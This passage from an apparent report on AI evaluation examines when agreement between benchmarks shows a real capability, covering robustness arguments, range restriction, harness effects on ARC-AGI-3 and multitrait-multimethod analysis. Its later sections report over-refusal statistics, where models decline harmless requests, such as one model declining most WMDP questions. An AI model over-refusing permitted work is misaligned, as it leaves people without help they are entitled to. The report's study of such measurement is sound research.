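Philosophers also disagree about whether agreement between models works like agreement between experiments. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, examines the limits of Schupbach's account when it is applied to models, whereas Dethier, in *The Unity of Robustness*, argues that the same factors determine how strongly either kind of agreement confirms a claim. The worked example favours Dethier, since nothing in it depends on where the two values come from. But the comparison must specify which claim the agreement is meant to support. If two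 statisticians compute a capability index from the same benchmark scores with different formulas, their agreement rules out the choice of formula as the source of the result, but it isn't evidence that the scores are sound.

### Agreement on an order, a rate and a number

A test of a claim is severe if a false claim would probably fail it. Two AI tests can agree on how models rank, how fast the best models improve, or the value of some quantity for a particular model, and these kinds of agreement differ in how severe a test they provide.

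When two tests rank models from different years in the same order, that is weak evidence that they measure the same ability. Newer models have advantages of many kinds, so two tests that measure quite different things may both rank them by release date. In terms of the example, c is high. If one of the orders were random, the tests would put five models in exactly the same order only one time in 120, which looks more demanding than one value in 20, but hardly anybody thinks the order is random. Agreement on order is a more severe test when the models are of similar age and size.

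A growth rate is a number, but methods can agree on it fairly easily. Proportional errors cancel out of the doubling time, so two suites can agree on it even if one of them is wrong about every horizon. The range of plausible rates may also be narrow. If everyone expects a doubling time of between three and twelve months, and estimates within 20% of each other count as equal, there are only about eight distinguishable values, and the likelihood ratio without shared error is 7 instead of 18. Two different abilities can also improve at the same rate if the same growth in spending drives both.

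Agreement on the size of a quantity is the hardest kind to get by accident, as long as a wide range of values was possible beforehand. Two suites can give the same horizon for the same model only if their units match, and an error that multiplies the results of only one suite will make them disagree. In the case of Brownian movement, Coko points out that nineteenth-century scientists had often argued for molecules from the movement's qualitative features, but the numerical agreement on Avogadro's number did most to convince the scientific community.

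According to *A Philosophical Approach to MOND* (2020), the philosopher John Losee considers agreement on the value of a new constant of nature the strongest possible evidence for the theory that contains it. The book applies this to Mordehai Milgrom's proposal to change the law of acceleration instead of assuming that galaxies contain dark matter. Different observations give similar values for the proposal's new constant. Most cosmologists still prefer dark matter, which is reasonable if dark matter could produce the same number, so Losee's claim seems too strong. Agreement on a value severely tests whether the value is stable, but it doesn't show what causes the value unless the methods also rule out the rival causes.

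### Does agreement add anything to good methods?

Robert Hudson, a philosopher at the University of Saskatchewan, denies that agreement has any special value. He thinks a result gets its support from the reliability of the procedure that produced it, so scientists should test their procedures and use the best one. According to Stegenga and Menon, he argues, for example, that in the case of the mesosome, biologists were swayed less by the number of methods that agreed than by evidence from a single method they considered more reliable.

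Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, tries to show that the opposing view leads to an absurd conclusion. Defenders of robustness usually require two methods to be independent in the sense that, once the claim is known to be true, one method's result provides no further information about the other's. But an experiment and its repetition a day later meet this requirement. If it were enough, scientists could raise their confidence to its limit by repeating one mediocre experiment, which they obviously can't.

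The conclusion assumes that the methods need to be independent only given that the claim is true. Stegenga and Menon also require them to be independent given that the claim is *false*. An experiment and its repetition fail this second condition, because a fault that produced the wrong answer the first time will probably produce it again. When both conditions hold, the likelihood ratios multiply, so two methods that each support a claim support it more strongly together. In the worked example, repetition is the case where c is close to 1, and the ratio is close to 1 as well.

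Hudson also describes ten witnesses who agree on the number plate of a taxi. Suppose the driver has a trick plate that can display false characters. The witnesses agree because they have similar eyes and read the same plate, so they all make the same error about the car's real number. Their agreement can establish what the plate displayed without establishing how the car is registered. Somebody could find the error by checking the registration papers, but not by asking an eleventh witness. Likewise, ten benchmarks that agree may show that some common property raises the scores without showing that it is the ability named in their titles.

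Hudson prefers to use different procedures to discover different properties of an object, and then ask whether the properties fit together. In the sixteenth century, several lines of evidence supported belief in an Earth-centred universe, but Galileo's later observations of different things, the phases of Venus and the moons of Jupiter, counted against it. Hudson's advice is sound, but it assumes that scientists already know which procedures are reliable. Sometimes they find out by comparing results, as when Perrin came to trust Einstein's formula because it gave the same N as the height experiments.

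Hudson is right that each method needs targeted tests. Nobody can infer the value of c from the agreement itself, because methods that share an error agree just as well as sound ones. Only examining the methods can show how likely a shared error is. But if the examination shows that one is unlikely, agreement adds support that no single method could have provided.

### Discordant evidence and the meaning of independence

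Jacob Stegenga, in a chapter of the volume by Soler and colleagues, objects that robustness is of little help where scientists most need it. Real evidence is often discordant, by which he means that different methods support competing hypotheses. His example is the spread of influenza. Doctors and nurses who treated patients concluded that the virus travels by close contact, but mathematical models and an outbreak among passengers on a grounded aeroplane suggested that it can travel through the air. Adding methods increased the disagreement, and there was no accepted rule for combining their results. Some results were expressed in different terms, so they could not even contradict each other without extra assumptions. The same difficulty arises in AI evaluation when one result is a percentage on an exam and another is a time horizon in hours.

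Stegenga accepts that agreement is valuable when it occurs, but his point limits how often the argument applies. If disagreement is common, researchers can also create agreement by leaving results out. Suppose they try five methods with 20 possible values each and report any two that match. Even with nothing to measure and no shared error, at least two of the five will match 42% of the time, compared with 5% for two methods chosen in advance. The likelihood ratio then cannot exceed 1/0.42, or about 2.4. Perrin's table is not entirely free of this problem, since between 1909 and 1913 it lost its row for the mobility of ions.

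Measurements of a number are discordant when they differ by more than their stated uncertainties allow, and such a disagreement is also evidence. In the worked example, two methods chosen in advance are 9.5 times as likely to disagree if the quantity is not real as if it is (0.95/0.1). With c = 0.3, the ratio is still 6.7. A possible shared error therefore removes most of the evidential value of an agreement but much less of the value of a disagreement. Both ratios assume that the methods would work well if the quantity were real, but in practice a disagreement often means that one of them is faulty.

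Stegenga's second objection is that nobody has a satisfactory definition of independence. Requiring methods to have no assumptions in common is impossible, and requiring them to rest on different theories is too crude, since two medical studies of different designs may share their theories and still have different weaknesses. He considers a compromise in which only the doubtful assumptions have to differ. For example, a randomised trial may use patients unlike the general population, and a comparison of existing patients with healthy people may suffer from biased selection. If both give the same answer, neither weakness is likely to explain it. But researchers have no general rule for telling which assumptions are doubtful, so they have to decide case by case.

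Stegenga and Menon show that even unrelated methods can mislead when somebody adds up their results. In their example, half of a detective's suspects are from La Jolla, California, and the murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, while both figures are 40% among the others. Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%. Although the hair and blood analyses are unrelated, the clues mislead because hair color and blood type are related among the suspects.

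The lack of a general definition of independence is less damaging than Stegenga suggests, because a robustness argument always concerns particular methods and a particular claim, and researchers can list the ways those methods might go wrong. This report defines methods as independent when their likely errors have different causes. That definition is close to Stegenga's compromise and also requires judgment. Schupbach's account makes the judgment more definite, because researchers who use it must identify which rival explanations remain.

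### Methods adjusted until they agree

Scientists often calibrate a new technique against an old one, and Stegenga cites William Bechtel's warning that the two may then no longer be independent, even if their results match. Researchers can also adjust a method informally, by looking for mistakes when their result differs from the accepted value and stopping once it matches. Coko therefore distinguishes theoretical independence from historical independence, since methods that rest on different theories may still have a history in which one shaped the other. Some of the determinations of Avogadro's number were independent in both respects.

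Agreement between calibrated methods is still evidence wherever the methods could have disagreed. Two thermometers adjusted to read 0° in melting ice and 100° in boiling water agree at those points by construction, but they could still differ at 50°. Similarly, if two capability indices give the same two models the same fixed scores by convention, only their agreement on other models is evidence.

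### Conditions for a robustness argument

When agreement between methods fails a condition on robustness, it gives less support than it seems to and the claim needs other evidence, though the claim may still be true. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty used six kinds of evidence to argue that a substance able to transform bacteria was DNA. Critics replied that all six came from the same purified material, which could have contained up to 5% undetected protein. The criticism was fair, but the substance did turn out to be DNA.

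An argument from the agreement of AI measures to the reality of a capability should meet these conditions:

1. **One stated claim.** The methods have the same measurand, and the author states whether the agreement is meant to support an order, a size, a common cause or a prediction.
2. **Methods that respond to the measurand.** There is evidence, apart from the agreement, that each method would give a different result if the quantity were different.
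3. **Room to disagree.** A wide range of results was possible beforehand, and the author estimates how often the methods would agree by chance or because of something as general as model size.
4. **Different causes of error.** The doubtful assumptions behind one method are not also behind the others. Where they do share one, separate evidence supports it.
5. **Rivals ruled out.** Each further method would probably have given a different result if some named rival explanation were true.
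6. **No adjustment to fit.** Nobody tuned the methods to each other on the point where they agree, or chose when to stop correcting them by looking at the agreement.
7. **A full count.** The author reports every method tried, including those that disagreed.

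## How far benchmarks and leaderboards rank models alike

Benchmarks tend to rank a mixed group of models in much the same order, but their rankings agree far less when the models are close in ability. Most of the evidence is observational. Researchers correlate existing scores, whereas some experiments first give every model the same preparation. High correlations in observational data directly support the claim that benchmarks rank models alike, but how strongly they support a common cause depends on which models the researchers compared.

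### Benchmark agreement testing

People who build a new benchmark often defend it by showing that it ranks models much as an established one does. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, call this benchmark agreement testing. The builder chooses an established benchmark as the reference, finds models with scores on both tests, computes a correlation, and calls the agreement high if it clears a threshold such as 0.7 or 0.8. Builders hope for a high correlation if they have made a cheaper version of an old test, and a low one if they claim to test a new ability.

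A study of results for over 200 models on dozens of benchmarks, up to January 2024, found that changing any one of the reference benchmark, the set of models or the correlation coefficient can change whether benchmarks appear to agree.

A comparison of seven well-known benchmarks shows how the choice of reference affects measured agreement. It used Kendall's τ, with 20 randomly chosen models for each pair of benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares answers to instructions, had a τ of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by human votes, but 0.57 with MT-Bench, in which an AI judge marks conversations. Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench would both have been reasonable references. Two tests rank a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of model pairs in the same order, so these values mean agreement on 91% and about 79% of pairs. The median τ across the 21 pairs of benchmarks was 0.75.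 The lowest, 0.36, was between Chatbot Arena and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which combines several fixed tests.

The choice of models matters at least as much. Between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, τ ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models the researchers included. Agreement was also lower when they picked models with adjacent ranks instead of sampling at random, especially in small groups. Perlitz and colleagues remark that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three models.

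The choice of coefficient matters because Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, tends to be higher than Kendall's τ. In their data, Pearson's correlation is roughly 0.86τ + 0.21. Two benchmarks with a τ of 0.65 would therefore have a Pearson correlation of about 0.77, so with a threshold of 0.7 they would agree by Pearson's measure but not by Kendall's.

The researchers recommend combining several references into one, sampling at least ten models at random, and reporting the agreement separately for wide and narrow groups of models. They also replace the fixed threshold with a comparison to other benchmarks. With arbitrary choices, the correlation for a benchmark had a standard deviation of 0.31. Following all the recommendations reduced this to 0.10. Another version of the paper, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, analyzes over 40 benchmarks and also finds that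 these choices have a large effect.

A steadier correlation is a better estimate of how similar two rankings are, but it doesn't show that either is right. Under the new threshold, a benchmark passes if its correlation with the reference is no more than one standard deviation below the average for its peers. If the correlations follow a bell curve, 84% of benchmarks pass whether that average is high or low, and an error they all share would go unnoticed.

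Perlitz and colleagues warn that high agreement does not prove that two benchmarks measure the same thing, since strong models are strong at many tasks. Low agreement is ambiguous too, because one of the tests may be noisy. In classical test theory, a test's reliability is its correlation with a repetition of itself. Random error limits the correlation between two tests to the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the limit is 0.73, even if both tests measure the same ability.

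### Release dates and model sizes

Epoch AI computed Spearman correlations for every pair of 15 benchmarks in its database (17 by another count on the same page). It kept only benchmarks for which every pair had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.73. Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them.

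These are Spearman coefficients. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a ρ of 0.73 corresponds to a Kendall's τ of only about 0.54. Tests in the same category would then put about 80% of model pairs in the same order, and tests in different categories about 75%. Some of the individual correlations may rest on as few as five models, which would make them very uncertain.

In its newsletter, Epoch AI takes the similar correlations within and between categories as a sign of a common factor behind AI capabilities, and uses them to justify its single index. But it also names the main confound, which is that models released years apart differ on almost any test, so benchmarks that cover long periods tend to correlate highly with each other. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, while Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December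 2024.

This effect can be large. Suppose two tests with unrelated content rank ten models, five from 2020 and five from 2026. Every new model beats every old one on both tests, but within each group, each test orders the models independently at random. The ranks 1 to 10 have a variance of 8.25, and the difference between the groups, whose average ranks are 3 and 8, accounts for 6.25 of it. The expected Spearman correlation is therefore 6.25/8.25, or 0.76, which is higher than Epoch AI's overall median, even though the order of same-year models on one test would not help predict their order on the other.

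Some factor analyses adjust for release date directly. A simpler way to see what a correlation implies for similar models is to apply the formula psychologists use for range restriction. They face the same problem with people, such as when a university knows the exam results only of the students it admitted.

Put both tests on scales with a standard deviation of 1, and let their correlation be r. The best straight-line prediction of a model's score on test 2 is then r times its score on test 1, and the errors of this prediction have a variance of 1 − r². Now keep only models that are more alike, so that the standard deviation on test 1 falls to u. If the line and the size of the errors stay the same, the covariance of the two tests becomes ru², and the variance of test 2 becomes r²u² + 1 − r². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation in the narrower group:

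r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

For r = 0.79 and u = 0.4, the numerator is 0.316. Under the root, 1 − 0.624 + 0.100 = 0.476, whose square root is 0.690. So r′ = 0.316/0.690, or about 0.46. The tests are the same, but the differences between the models have shrunk while the errors are as large as before.

| Spread compared with the original, u | Same category (0.79) | All pairs (0.73) | Different categories (0.68) |
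|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The formula is for Pearson correlations, so it only approximates the change in Epoch AI's rank correlations. It also treats the spread on test 1 as the spread of ability. If both tests measure one ability with equal amounts of error, and the spread of that ability shrinks to 0.4 times its original size, the correlation falls from 0.79 to 0.38 instead of 0.46. The formula also applies when the spread grows, so two tests that correlate at 0.3 among models of one year would correlate at 0.69 in a group with three times the spread.

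Differences in model size have a similar effect. In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 11 openly available models from four families on 15 benchmarks, five each in mathematics, general reasoning, and knowledge and understanding. For each benchmark, they averaged its Kendall's τ with the other four in its group, counting anything above 0.7 as high consistency. The averages range from 0.52 to 0.79, with a mean of 0.72.

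However, the 11 models chosen differ clearly in size. Three have fewer than 2 billion parameters, four have 7 or 8 billion, and four have between 32 and 72 billion. Suppose two tests ranked the models only by these three size classes, with a random order within each class. They would agree on all 40 pairs of models from different classes, and on average the agreements and disagreements among the other 15 pairs would cancel out. The expected τ would be 40/55, or 0.73, almost exactly the observed mean.

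Model size can't fully explain the results. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 averaged 64.3% across the benchmarks, slightly above the 63.4% of the older 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The tests therefore probably also share some sensitivity to better training, but this is far from showing that the five tests in each group measure one ability.

AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, agreed least with the other benchmarks but got the best overall quality score in the study. Models' scores ranged widely, from 0 to 53%, and larger models rarely failed questions that smaller ones in the same family solved. A year's AIME has only 30 questions, so the score of a model with a true success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. AIME's low agreement with other tests may therefore be partly noise.

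### Fixed tests and human votes

Chatbot Arena works very differently from a fixed test. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes it, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, "tie" or "both are bad". Only then does the visitor learn which models they were. The site converts the votes into ratings, much as chess federations do with game results. It has no answer key that could contain mistakes and no fixed list of questions for models to memorise, so if its rankings agree with those from fixed tests, neither fault is likely to be the reason.

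The table shows how closely several tests agree with votes. The first three rows come from Perlitz and colleagues. The Arena-Hard row comes from *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025). Its first value averages in the ranking from IFEval, a test of following instructions, and its second does not. The remaining rows come from *RSI Arena* (2026), which collected its own votes.

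| Test | How it scores answers | Models | Agreement with votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | AI judge | 20 | τ = 0.87 |
| MMLU | Answer key | 20 | τ = 0.76 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Mostly answer keys | 20 | τ = 0.36 |
| Arena-Hard | AI judge | 23 | ρ = 0.91 or 0.95 |
| WildBench | AI judge | 10 | ρ = 0.95 |
| GPQA (science questions) | Answer key | 10 | ρ = 0.77 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | Answer key | 10 | ρ = 0.10 |
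| HMMT (mathematics) | Answer key | 10 | ρ = −0.30 |

Tests that use an AI judge to rate chat answers match the human votes most closely. Tests with one right answer per question vary much more in how well they match, and the competition mathematics in *RSI Arena* has a correlation of only 0.10 with the votes. With ten models, though, only a correlation above about 0.65 in either direction is distinguishable from chance, so a moderate positive relation could easily have produced that figure.

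High agreement between AI judges and voters may also come from a shared taste. In *RSI Arena*, voters who preferred one of two answers of unequal length chose the longer one 72% of the time. Adjusting the ratings for style shrank the gap between the best and worst models from 365 to 208 points, but barely changed the correlation between the ratings and the models' overall progress on benchmarks, which went from 0.73 to 0.72. Style therefore accounted for little of the votes' agreement with the benchmarks, although it accounted for much of the gap between models.

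Rankings based on preference and on correctness can differ even when the models' task is to judge answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranks 21 models on three benchmarks by how well they assess other models' answers. Only two models were in the top three on all three benchmarks, and ten moved by at least four places between two benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B was 5th on MT-Bench, which is about preferences, and 19th on JudgeBench, which is about objective correctness. Range restriction again explains part of this instability, because all the judges' scores on MT-Bench lie within 13.5 percentage points, compared with 60.4 on JudgeBench.

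Comparisons of only a few models are common in this literature, and their results can range from close agreement to disagreement. For five models, *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of conversations in European languages, reports a τ of 0.60 between its ranking and the Arena's, 0.40 with GPQA Diamond, 0.20 with the exam HLE and 0.00 with BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. Five models form ten pairs, and these values mean that two, three, four and five of the pairs are in the opposite order. The paper treats the figures as descriptive only. *DR-Arena* (2026) reports a ρ of 0.94 between its automated ranking of research agents and human votes on answers from models that search the web, while two fixed research benchmarks correlated negatively with the votes. In a list of six, swapping two neighbours is enough to lower ρ from 1 to 0.94.

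New benchmarks also tend to show the highest agreement with other rankings in their builders' own tests. In the comparison of 23 models, *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* found that every alignment benchmark agreed less with Chatbot Arena than its builders had reported at release. This may be because newer models are closer in performance than the original ones were, or because the builders made choices that favoured agreement. The published figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

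Rankings based on votes can also be biased. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) quotes Singh and colleagues, who found that some companies had privately tested many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result. If a company tests ten equally good variants, the highest-rated one will on average land about 1.5 standard errors above its true rating. This can easily change the order of closely ranked models, but it hardly affects the order of a strong model and a weak one.

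### The leading models in late 2026

The leading models are close in age and ability, so range restriction should make their ranking unstable. In November 2026 the two main contenders were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Measure | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, Fable at maximum effort | 65 | 62 | Fable |
| Artificial Analysis index, Fable at a lower setting | 62 | 62 | Neither |
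| Epoch Capabilities Index | Level | Level | Neither |
| GDPx | Behind | Substantially ahead | Astra |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 81.2% | 70.3% | Fable |

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine sets of tests. O'Shei (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable took an average of 45 minutes per task to reach a score of 65. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the leading models tie at 62 when the effort setting is reduced from "max" to "xhigh". Changing how long a model may work can therefore create or remove a lead.

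The scoring method can also reverse the ranking of two models from the same company. Fable 5.2 is Anthropic's choice for the hardest technical work and outscores the smaller Claude Opus 5.5 on most benchmarks. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Opus still leads on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, where a judge evaluates the finished work.

On ARC-AGI-3, the setup affects scores more than the choice between the leading models does. The test places a model in unfamiliar interactive puzzles without telling it the rules or the goal. The model works through a harness, the software that passes it information and controls what it can remember between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's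 internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% with the adapter, but it scored 70.3% with the standard harness. Fable leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, as Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Astra is therefore about 11 points behind Fable when both use the standard harness. Comparing Astra's adapted score with Fable's standard one puts Astra about 19 points ahead, but that comparison doesn't hold the setup constant.

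The setup also affected other models' scores. This version's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% without the adapted setup and 99.9% with it, and the adapted run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar jump for GPT-5.6 Sol after the company set it to retain its reasoning and condense conversations. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's settings.

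The two harnesses measure different things, so neither is simply the correct one. The standard harness measures what a model can do through a minimal interface that is the same for every company. The adapter measures what it can do with memory features its provider has built for it, which is closer to how customers may use it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 20.5 points on the standard harness (49.8% against 70.3%) but by only 2.5 points with the adapters, where it scores 97.5%. The two models rank in the same order in both setups, but the size of the gap between them depends on the harness.

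## Whether tests of the same ability agree more than tests of different abilities

Agreement between two mathematics tests is weaker evidence of mathematical ability if a test of legal knowledge ranks the models in the same order. Epoch AI's benchmarks, for example, agreed nearly as well across subjects as within them. Psychologists had the same problem with tests of personality and intelligence. Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that a test needs both convergent validity, which is strong agreement with other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity, which is weaker agreement with tests of different things. Kearns applies both requirements to AI. If MATH, FrontierMath and AIME all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of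 something else.

### A matrix of abilities and methods

Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait, which the test is meant to measure, and a method, which could also be used to measure other traits. The score on a multiple-choice mathematics exam depends on mathematical ability and also on skill at multiple-choice exams. To separate the two, researchers must measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and put all the correlations in a table, which Campbell and Fiske called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. In the invented example below, researchers test many models on mathematics and reading, using both multiple-choice questions and written answers that an examiner marks.

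| | Maths, choice | Reading, choice | Maths, written | Reading, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Reading, choice | 0.45 | (0.90) | | |
| Maths, written | 0.70 | 0.25 | (0.90) | |
| Reading, written | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.45 | (0.90) |

The numbers in brackets are the tests' reliabilities. The 0.70s come from tests of the same ability by different methods, and they should be higher than all the other unbracketed values. The 0.45s come from tests of different abilities by the same method. The 0.25s come from tests that share neither ability nor method, and they should be the lowest. With three or more abilities, the pattern should also repeat across methods. If mathematics correlates more strongly with logic than with reading on multiple-choice tests, it should do so on written tests too.

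Suppose a test score is the sum of four unrelated parts: general ability (25% of the variance), the specific ability being tested (45%), the test method (20%) and random error (10%). The correlation between two tests is the share of variance they have in common. It is 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70 for tests of the same ability that use different methods, and 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45 for tests of different abilities that use the same method. If general ability instead accounts for 65% of the variance and the specific ability for 5%, two mathematics tests with different methods still have a correlation of 0.70, but the correlation between a mathematics test and a reading test with different methods rises from 0.25 to 0.65. The two cases can't be told apart from the 0.70 alone, so agreement between mathematics tests is not enough to show that they measure mathematics.

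A test can therefore fail because it agrees too well with tests of other abilities. Campbell and Fiske cite R. L. Thorndike's 1936 study of a social intelligence test. Three of its subtests correlated 0.28 on average with each other, but 0.33 with subtests of general mental alertness that used different kinds of question. Sharing a method can also raise correlations more than sharing a trait does. In a 1937 study of rats, hunger and thirst correlated 0.87 when the experimenter measured both with an activity wheel, about as high as the reliability of either measure. Hunger measured with the wheel correlated only 0.48 with hunger measured in an obstruction box.

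Another of their examples uses tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge, each given in words and in pictures. The average correlation is 0.56 between tests of the same knowledge in different forms, 0.64 between tests of different knowledge in the same form, and 0.47 between tests that share neither. Sharing a form therefore adds about 0.17 to the correlation, while sharing the type of knowledge adds only 0.09. Campbell and Fiske warn that the remaining 0.47 has no clear interpretation. It could come from a competence that people pick up in workshops, or from things all four tests had in common, such as multiple-choice questions, machine-read answer sheets and test-taking motivation.

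### Applying the method to 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues adapted this approach to AI in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026). They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. The open models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. Every benchmark consisted of single prompts that software could score, and the researchers sampled 1,000 questions from the larger ones.

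They grouped the benchmarks by what each one's own paper said it measured, giving similar descriptions a shared label. For example, the SG-Bench paper refers to "safety discrimination capabilities" and the Aegis paper to a "content safety dataset", so they labeled both *safety detection*. For benchmarks from HELM, an earlier large collection, they used HELM's categories where these existed. Seventeen benchmarks had capability labels (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization). The other 39 had safety labels: refusal of harmful requests, over-refusal (declining harmless ones), safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behavior and bias.

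Desai and colleagues then dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings they did not trust. On BoolQ, IMDB, CIVICS and the stereotype part of DecodingTrust, the best model beat the median model by less than 5% of the possible range. On WikiFact, Dyck, bAbI and the abstract version of Synthetic Reasoning, scores depended on how models formatted their answers, and three models that HELM had also tested ranked in a different order than they had in HELM. For instance, the bAbI prompt required a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers such as "west north", and 47 models got all 52 wrong. Comparing only three models is a weak check, because a random ordering would match HELM's one time in six.

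For the remaining 48 benchmarks, they computed Spearman's ρ between every pair of rankings. They also compared individual answers on the 37 benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong. For each pair of these benchmarks, they fitted the one-parameter item response model twice, once with one ability per AI model for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They held back a fifth of the answers and measured how well each version predicted them using AUC, the chance that a version gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, separate abilities should barely raise the AUC.

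| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept, average | 0.012 |
| Two knowledge tests | 0.002 |
| Two reasoning tests | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Same safety concept, average | 0.032 |
| Two refusal tests | 0.021 |
| Two over-refusal tests | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

### Capability tests agree everywhere, safety tests often do not

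Capability tests of different abilities agreed as well as tests of the same ability. The difference between the two average correlations rounded to 0.00 when summarization, which did stand apart, was left out. Answers to single questions support the same conclusion, since explaining them required separate abilities slightly more for two reasoning tests than for a reasoning test and a knowledge test. In terms of the invented matrix, the part specific to each labeled ability is missing.

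Safety tests often disagreed even with other tests of the same concept. Their average correlation within a concept was 0.29 lower than that of capability tests, and many pairs of refusal, safety-detection or bias tests had correlations near or below zero. The gap was wider among models released from October 2024 onward (0.38) than among older ones (0.21), so weak early models did not cause it. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) also cites refusal rates for one model that range from 13% to 58% across over-refusal benchmarks, although benchmarks that give different rates can still rank models in the same order.

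Some of the low correlations may be noise. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) criticise the original 1959 procedure for using observed correlations, which random error lowers, and recommend estimating the correlations between the underlying traits instead. Desai and colleagues also used observed correlations. But at least part of the disagreement is systematic, because noise would not make assuming separate abilities improve predictions of answers the researchers had held back. That improvement was nearly three times as large for safety tests as for capability tests.

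Scores on several kinds of safety test also correlated with capability. Ignoring sign, tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated slightly more strongly with capability tests than with tests of other safety concepts, by 0.04 on average. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behavior. One of the unsafe-behavior tests, WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer security as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, so a well-informed model appears more dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions, and the researchers counted these refusals as wrong answers, so a low score can come from either ignorance or caution.

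Refusal and over-refusal were the one pair of abilities that the tests did distinguish. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so the two scores have an average correlation of −0.42 when higher is better on both. The correlation was −0.51 among older models and −0.30 among newer ones. Most of these tests use an AI judge to decide whether a model refused, so if the method alone produced the agreement, the correlation should have been positive. A judge that mistakes ordinary answers for refusals could still create a negative correlation. But when Desai and colleagues replaced their usual judge with another model on four benchmarks, the correlation moved only to −0.48.

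The large AUC gain for this pair exaggerates how separate the two concepts are. In a model with a single ability for both tests, whatever raises one score must raise the other, so the model will fit badly even if one trait, general caution, pushes the two scores in opposite directions. Desai and colleagues reversed the privacy and unsafe-behavior scores for this reason before comparing them with capability, but they mention no such reversal for refusal and over-refusal. A correlation of −0.42 is too weak for caution alone to explain both scores, unless the tests are very noisy. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found no relation between over-refusal and safety scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks. With only 17 models, that result is compatible with a true correlation of −0.42.

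### Scoring format and the bias tests

Desai and colleagues used a regression to predict the correlation between two of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks from whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared a scoring format (multiple choice, free answers that must match a key, or free answers marked by an AI judge). The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they classified formats only by whether an AI judge was used, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058.

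The comparison is less decisive than these figures suggest. None of the reasoning and comprehension benchmarks had an AI judge, whereas all but one of the refusal benchmarks did. Because having an AI judge and testing refusal almost always coincide here, a regression cannot reliably separate their effects. The exception is the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, whose ranking was closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of the other refusal tests. But it is only one benchmark, and picking an option is a different task from declining a request. Campbell and Fiske's design would also need reasoning tests with an AI judge, which this comparison lacks.

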